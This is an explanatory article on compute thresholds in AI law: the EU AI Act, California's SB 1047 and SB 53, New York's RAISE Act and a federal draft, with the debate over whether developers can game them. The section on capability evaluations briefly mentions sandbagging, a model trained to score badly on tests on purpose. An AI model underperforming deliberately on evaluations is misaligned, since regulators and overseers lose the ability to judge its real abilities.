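# Training compute thresholds in AI regulation and how they can be gamed

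## What a training compute threshold is and which laws set one

A training compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which training an AI model triggers legal duties for the developer. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have written such thresholds into law or tried to. Some of the duties are light, such as publishing a short description of the model. Others require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities and report accidents to a government agency.

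Legislators use training compute thresholds to regulate the few models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, while leaving everyone else who works with AI alone. Nobody can measure a model's dangers before it exists, but a developer can estimate in advance how much computation a training run will take. Legislators therefore use computation as a rough indicator of what a model will be able to do, which works as long as the two remain closely related.

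### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. American statutes refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes whole-number arithmetic.

A FLOP is a count of operations, and people often confuse it with FLOP/s, a speed measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, spells out FLOPs as operations per second and then uses the term for totals. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both measures, requiring reports on models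 above 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the model threshold.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most of them usually occur in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on smaller and more specialised data, have traditionally used far less compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, while some laws count more than that.

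For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers split the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the parameters, N includes only the parameters in use.

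Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American one of 10^26. A developer planning a model of this size can use the same calculation before training begins to find that it would cross 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion.

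Compute became a stand-in for capability because of scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers found between the resources put into a model and how well it predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss, its prediction error on text it has not seen, falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided the developer enlarges the model and its data together. In their fit, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by roughly 11 percent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss also did better on practical tasks, but the link between compute and practical tasks is much less smooth. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic,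 and that performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator who knows a model's training compute can predict its loss quite well and its general ability roughly, but can hardly predict its particular dangers.

### The rules and their status

The table lists the main rules that use a compute threshold, including two that never became law and one that a later president withdrew.

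| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Further conditions | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| The same order, biological models | 10^23 | The same reports | Training data mainly biological sequences | Rescinded January 2025 |
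| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk; duties to evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Provider may contest; Commission may designate other models | In force |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Indication that a model is "general-purpose"; duties on documentation and copyright | Model generates language, or images or video from text | In use, as guidance |
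| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, incident reports | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force |
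| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Published safety protocol, incident reports | Annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted, with later amendments |
| Draft federal bill (October 2026) | 10^25 | Independent evaluation; a federal court may block a model | In the framework behind it: $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Leaked discussion draft, under revision |

Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers must report, and the threshold applied only until the secretary did so. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that a public database of large models, checked on 30 December 2024, listed none above 10^26, though about 20 appeared to exceed 10^25. President Trump rescinded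 the order three weeks later, but according to CSIS, 10^26 remains the reference point for most state bills.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and works differently. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The burden is on the provider to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may accept or reject its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold through what EU law calls a delegated act, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of compute rules, lists the 10^25 presumption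 as in force.

The much lower European figure of 10^23 comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies tell whether they have a general-purpose model. The Act itself does not use it as a test. A model trained with more compute than that will normally count as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its provider must then keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The US order set the same number for biological models, but for a different reason. It gave them a lower threshold than other models because a fairly small model trained on genetic or protein sequences might already be dangerous.

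### California's veto and what followed it

California's first attempt to set a threshold was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a draft from that May, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. As reaching that performance took less compute, this wording would have brought models below 10^26 operations under the bill if they matched the 2024 standard on common benchmarks.

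Legislators later dropped the clause and required a cost of more than $100 million instead. An analysis of an intermediate version from the California State Assembly has a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, choosing the compute figure from 2027 onwards. The final text gave that job to the Government Operations Agency. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. (CSIS gives the fine-tuning figure as 10^25, which is too low.)

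Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the threshold was central to his stated reason. He wrote in his veto message that the question was whether to regulate based on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

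Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. His objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, since neither covers a small but dangerous model. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would also have regulated computing cluster operators and outside auditors. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents. This may explain why Newsom accepted the threshold, since a crude test for choosing models is easier to accept when a wrong choice only means some paperwork for a company. That explanation is inferred from the two bills, as Newsom's veto message did not promise to accept 10^26 in a milder bill.

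*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53 in the legislation archive AGORA, sets out two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one and intends to use that many. Whatever its revenue, a frontier developer must publish a short report before releasing the model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Summaries often get the law's scope wrong. CSIS, for example, describes it as covering only models whose developers exceed the $500 million threshold.

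SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour a count of operations over most alternatives. The department can only recommend, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature passes another law, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act.

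Pressure for such a statute is building. In November 2026, the California governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced several AI bills, including AB 1, which would build on SB 53.

### Other states and a federal draft

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with almost the same threshold as California's law. An earlier version combined 10^26 FLOP with a $100 million compute cost. It had a second tier for models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS links that tier to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed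 in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, drops the distillation tier and combines 10^26 FLOP with $500 million in revenue.

Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law applies to models that took massive computing power to train and bring in more than $500 million a year. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it requires developers to use outside evaluators. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage, measures compute in dollars instead of operations. Its thresholds are $5 million for the model itself and $100 million across all the developer's models in the past year.

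The federal draft would bring the lower, European figure to the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the draft and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechSpot (*Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026) that the bill represents the company's Advanced AI Framework. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company added that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a capability-based threshold might then make sense.

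The investor David Sacks criticized the 10^25 threshold the day after the leak. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced, he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the compute threshold alone, because training runs of that size become more common as chips improve. But the framework's financial test would still exempt a young company that trained a large model on a modest budget.

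Safety-focused critics were less concerned with the threshold itself than with its legal consequences. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. More models would then come under a compute rule, but state legislators could no longer write a stricter one. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

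### Thresholds, ceilings and gaming

None of the rules in the table limits the size of the model a developer may train. A developer who crosses a threshold takes on duties, but may then train a model ten times larger. A ceiling, by contrast, is a fixed amount of some measured quantity that developers may not exceed. SB 27, one of the California bills of 7 December 2026, would move toward a ceiling, but it has only been introduced. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, describes limits on the proportion of computing power that companies may devote to AI research and development, and possibly absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance.

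If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ceiling would keep the model from everyone. A company facing a threshold may well decide that complying with the duties costs less than staying below it. Under a ceiling it has no such choice, so a company that wants a more capable model must find a way to get one without adding to the measured compute.

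Gaming a threshold means lawfully changing the quantity it measures to escape the rule, without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. A company that hides part of a training run from a regulator is breaking the law, not gaming the rule. A company that trains a weaker model to stay under 10^25 is not gaming it either, since the weaker model presumably carries less risk. It would be gaming the rule if it lowered the count but kept the model just as capable. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, made this complaint about the EU's threshold in 2024, saying that it rewards providers for getting under the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

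Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Before any law set a compute threshold, developers used compute wherever it added the most capability, so the two rose together and a regulator could estimate capability from compute. Once a law places extra burdens on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a developer whose next model would land just over the threshold has a reason to get the last part of its capability some other way. If enough developers do so, models just below the threshold become about as capable as models just above it, and the threshold becomes a poor way to separate more capable models from less capable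 ones.

A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on what the law requires above it. A company seems unlikely to redesign a training run to avoid the short report that SB 53 requires of smaller frontier developers. The European duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks are more burdensome, and an outright ceiling would prevent a developer from training the model at all.

A threshold can also stop tracking capability when nobody is trying to avoid it. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, rises as researchers find better methods. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that improved algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two and a half years later, and a developer could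 fall below the American threshold without intending to.

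## The case for training compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds agree with critics that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger, but defend it as an easy way to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make this argument at length in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, reach a similar conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and also describe how lawmakers and courts could use the count.

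### What a count of operations offers a regulator

Heim and Koessler's central claim is that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Risk rises with capability partly because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things, and partly because more people will rely on it. All three relationships are loose, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They give no correlations, but if each were 0.8, for example, and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler also concede that some risks may shrink as models improve, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

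Because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, a law can require precautions during the run, such as better protection against theft of the model. A test of the finished model comes too late for that. But the regulator may not get much warning. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 report by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers typically become certain they will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run.

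Training compute is also easy to measure. Besides using the formula based on parameters and tokens, a developer can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second when running at 40 percent of that peak. They reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but it could determine whether a model close to one of them counts as above or below it.

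Outsiders can check a developer's figures for hardware use. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record chip-hours for billing. Those records show roughly how much computation a customer bought without exposing the model's design or training data. Checking a claim about the model's abilities would require much closer access. The advantage shrinks when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and the European Commission would need help from other governments to get their records.

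High thresholds also spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much. But this protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research that found the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $7 million run would cost $700,000 after seven years. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the compute test with another, such as the $100 million cost condition in SB 1047.

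Both papers also list resistance to gaming as an advantage, but this is the weakest part of the case. Heim and Koessler reason that, for a given model design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a less capable model, whereas a developer can deliberately get a low score on a known benchmark (a standard test of ability) without making the model less capable. But developers can change the design and method. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than circumvention, which may be fair to developers but doesn't help a regulator find a capable model trained with less compute. Pistillo and colleagues also list circumvention among the limitations, and Pistillo later wrote a separate paper about the loopholes with Villalobos.

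### Why they call it a filter

Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would attach only modest consequences to it. In general, they want crude measures to trigger light, provisional duties, and burdensome or final duties to depend on better measures.

In their scheme, a developer whose planned run will cross the threshold first notifies the regulator, then evaluates the model for dangerous abilities and assesses how those abilities could cause harm. The results decide which safeguards the model needs. Crossing the threshold does not establish that the model is dangerous, and a developer that took precautions while awaiting the results, such as tighter security, may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The threshold works if regulators know which models are coming and companies have spent enough to understand the models they are building.

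Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Users are easy to count, and a platform of that size is worth a closer look, even though crossing the threshold does not itself make it harmful. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a more thorough study only if it does.

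Executive Order 14110 suited the use of compute as a first filter because it required only reports. The EU AI Act is a harder case because it also requires providers of models above its compute threshold to reduce risks. Heim and Koessler argue that a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and that the codes of practice under the Act can match safeguards to test results. They would keep compute out of most other AI rules because a biased hiring tool does harm whatever its size, and small models raise copyright and privacy problems as well as large ones.

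Some people who are less keen on compute thresholds also support using them as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, advises against using training compute alone, but concludes that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as a cheap initial screen. Under SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, compute alone triggers only the lighter tier of duties.

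### The cost of a wrong answer

Any such filter will flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The developer of a flagged harmless model has to file a notice and pay for an evaluation that finds nothing. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to examine it, and the public may be using it before anyone discovers what it can do.

A little arithmetic shows why this favours casting the net wide. Let p be the chance that a model of a given size is dangerous, H the harm that scrutiny would prevent if it is, and E the cost of the scrutiny. Examining the model is worthwhile when

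p × H > E

If an evaluation cost $1 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm (both figures are invented), it would be worth evaluating any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it illustrates the reasoning behind a cautious threshold.

It also assumes that evaluators have time to spare. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 operations at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could examine 25 models properly, but with 2,000 its staff would spend most of their time on harmless ones and so would probably overlook some of the dangerous ones.

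Heim and Koessler described three possible thresholds, based on the sizes of models in 2024. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only models larger than any then known, whose abilities were the hardest to predict. A threshold of 10^25 would also cover the leading models of the time, and one of 10^24 would add a wide margin of safety but produce many false alarms. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might also allow for later improvements to a model. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A regulator worried about what a 10^26 model could do might therefore start examining models at 10^25.

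No realistic threshold will catch every dangerous model. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Such specialised programs need far less compute than a large language model, so the filter is only safe to rely on if the law has another way of reaching small models. The Commission's power to designate models gives the EU such a route, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

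### Why not measure danger directly

Heim and Koessler compared eleven measures that a regulator might use, seven of which are shown in the table. Their ratings are first-pass judgements, not experimental results.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of gaming | Known before training? | Ease of outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
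| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

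Training compute gets only a medium rating for its link to risk, which is what the regulator cares about. It still ranks first because it scores well on every other criterion, and an entry test has to be quick, early and hard to dispute. This ranking depends heavily on compute's high rating for difficulty of gaming, and a reader who doubts that rating will see a smaller lead over the alternatives.

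Risk estimates, which cover how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, come closest to what regulators want to know. But there is little history for estimating the chance that a new kind of model causes a catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement and may overlook the scenario that matters. Heim and Koessler would use these estimates to inform decisions about safeguards, but don't think they are mature enough to determine them.

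Capability evaluations, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), reveal more about a model than its training compute does. However, slightly rewording a question can change the model's answer, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. There are also competing tests for the same skill, with no agreement on which to use or when in development to run them. A company could also train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Pistillo and colleagues add that evaluations are reliable only once the model exists, so a company would have to pay for the training before learning whether the law applied.

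Effective compute is an attempt to correct the count for better algorithms, much as economists correct prices for inflation. It states how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some earlier year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

If efficiency doubles every nine months, it increases by a factor of 2^4 = 16 in three years. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would have effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2023 terms. A threshold set in effective compute could stay the same while methods improved.

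The efficiency gain is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as the same performance. A regulator could compare models by their loss, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of practical abilities. Using benchmark scores instead would bring back the problems of capability evaluations, including the risk of gaming. The figure could also reveal a company's progress on algorithms to its competitors. Heim and Koessler consider the measure promising and suitable for use inside companies, but in 2024 they advised regulators against using it.

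Parameter and data counts add little to training compute, which already reflects both. Parameters are easy to count, but a developer can easily lower the count by pruning a model, which removes parameters that contribute little, without making it much less capable. Data quality matters as well as quantity, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could harm, but it is known only after release and doesn't measure the risk from a model stolen before then. Heim and Koessler would use it alongside compute to catch the most widely used models.

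### What courts and agencies could do with the number

Pistillo and colleagues think compute could matter in law even where no statute sets a threshold. In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. If a developer trained a model with far more compute than its predecessors, it had reason to expect greater abilities, and so perhaps greater dangers. If the developer had publicly promised to secure its models, a court might also consider compute in deciding how much security the promise required. Breaking the promise could also lead to a false advertising claim.

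These are suggestions about how judges could reason and don't describe actual rulings. The argument could also help the wrong defendant, since the maker of a small but dangerous model might cite its low compute as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Their advice on drafting is more immediately useful. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, which is slow for a threshold that may need to change often. Congress could let the agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards. Congress could also set a date for each review, as SB 53 does. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

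### Which way the number should move

Better algorithms give a regulator reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering such models. But smaller companies can then train them too, so a lower threshold would burden many more of these companies and give the regulator more models to examine.

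Heim and Koessler see further reasons to raise the threshold. Evaluations may show that models of a certain size are harmless. Society may also become better at coping with a given ability, for example if defenders use AI to repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Cheaper chips bring more companies over the threshold, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more capable. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters of the AI Act misunderstood this when they listed "increased hardware efficiency" among the grounds for changing the number.

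In 2024 they recommended checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needed changing. They also described a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run, but thought regulators should still be able to override it. They did not say how to weigh reasons for raising the threshold against reasons for lowering it, so two regulators following their advice could change it in opposite directions.

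### What Heim and his colleagues changed in 2025

Heim also co-authored the report by Erben and colleagues, published by the Joint Research Centre in October 2025, which makes rather different recommendations. Koessler was not an author, and the report notes that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Erben and colleagues still call compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, but they write that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers get more of their gains from later training and from extra computation while a model answers a question.

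Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total. Then DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Erben and colleagues now recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. They admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

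The purpose of the threshold also changed. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they propose raising the European figure to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. This eases the dilemma over algorithms, because regulators would no longer have to lower the threshold as a given level of ability takes less compute to reach. But a model as capable as one that worried regulators in 2024 could later go unexamined because larger models had overtaken it. Erben and colleagues accept this, partly because society may have adapted by then and partly because the Commission could still designate the model. The European Commission (2025) said that the series of studies that includes their report had informed its guidelines for providers, but the threshold in the Act remains 10^25.

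Erben and colleagues also write that it would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely" if developers stopped training larger models and instead kept improving existing ones with cheap post-training, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, was more doubtful the same month, arguing that thresholds may become less useful as a trigger for scrutiny if developers rely on extra computation after release. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* used pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Ansari, writing in September 2026, still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen during training, but not a way to govern what happens to a model afterwards.

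## Sara Hooker's case against a fixed number

In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a long essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in which she called compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Executive Order 14110 was in effect at the time, and the EU AI Act was about to enter into force.

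Hooker was head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Two of the small models she praises in the essay, Command R and Aya 23, came from Cohere. It isn't obvious whether the company stood to gain from her argument. It would benefit if people believed compact models perform well, but it would also face more scrutiny if regulators stopped choosing models by size. Hooker also sought out people who disagreed with her, and she thanks Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main defence of thresholds, for comments on her drafts.

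### The argument

Hooker's reasoning fits into five premises and a conclusion:

1. The relationship between training compute and risk keeps changing, as developers learn to get more ability from the same compute.
2. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute.
3. The laws define the count of operations so loosely that developers can easily manipulate it.
4. None of the laws explains why it uses 10^25 or 10^26 and not some other number.
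5. Training compute is spread very unevenly across models and the pattern changes quickly, so a fixed number will end up in the wrong place.

Therefore a fixed amount of training compute is a poor way to decide which models need scrutiny.

Hooker opposes relying on a single, fixed compute threshold. She would still use compute as one of several measures, with a cut-off that can change each year.

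Of Hooker's five premises, only the complaint about loose definitions is directly about gaming, so better counting rules would answer only that one. Even if every developer reported its compute honestly and never thought about the law when designing a model, training methods would still improve, abilities would still be hard to predict, the numbers chosen as thresholds would still lack a justification, and a fixed threshold would still go out of date. Gaming does make the changing relationship between compute and risk a bigger problem, because developers could use the same methods that save them money to stay under a threshold.

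### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's main evidence that the relationship is changing comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The site ran the same tests on every model people submitted, all of which had public parameters. Hooker took the best model of 13 billion parameters or fewer submitted each day. In two years, the average of these daily best scores rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent. She also found that a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best small one.

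Small models clearly improved, but the two plots probably exaggerate the change. The day's best score tends to rise when more people submit models, even if the typical model gets no better. The number of large models that score below a small one can also grow just because there are more large models on the site. Because the tests are public, developers can train models on the questions. Hugging Face replaced its tests in June 2024, partly because some newer models showed signs of this.

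A bigger difficulty is that Hooker sorts the models by parameter count, while the laws count operations. Her best-known comparisons have the same problem. She writes that Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi, is "easily outperformed" by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B likewise beats BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers, with only 4.5 percent of BLOOM's 176 billion parameters. Estimating operations with the formula given earlier, six times parameters times training tokens, produces a rather different ranking. The table uses the token counts that the developers published.

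| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

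BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers used only about half as much compute to train it. A small model that beats BLOOM may therefore have used more training compute. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, models have generally been getting smaller, but developers have been training them for longer. A compute threshold accounts for this longer training, unlike a parameter count.

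Falcon is better evidence for Hooker. Its training took about five times as much compute as that of Llama 3 8B. She gives no scores for the pair, but if she is right about which is better, a threshold of 10^24, one of the three that Heim and Koessler considered, would have covered Falcon but not the more capable model. None of the five models in the table reached the European threshold or the higher American one, so the comparisons cannot show directly that either threshold misclassifies models.

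They also mix models of different ages. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Meta reported scores of about 68 percent for Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, and 53 percent for Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. But Llama 3 70B, released the same day as the 8B version, scored 82 percent.

### The reply from defenders of thresholds

In October 2024, the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the newsletter Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It grants that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers, such as real help with building a biological weapon, will therefore probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before them.

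Transformer suggests setting a threshold between the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, and testing every model that crosses it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold for the next generation. Only the test results would lead to restrictions.

Hooker's leaderboard evidence shows that a given level of performance needs fewer parameters each year, but the largest new models could still be the most capable. To show that a compute threshold misses frontier models, she would have needed a model that matched the best systems of its time with far less training compute. The leaderboard was unlikely to include one because it left out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that led the field.

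But the reply covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability. In a footnote, Transformer sets aside whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models, which is the question where Hooker's evidence matters most. A regulator using Transformer's rising threshold would catch the first model able to help a novice make a pathogen, but could miss an equally capable model trained with less compute a few years later. Catching the first would still be valuable, because the regulator would learn what to look for in the others.

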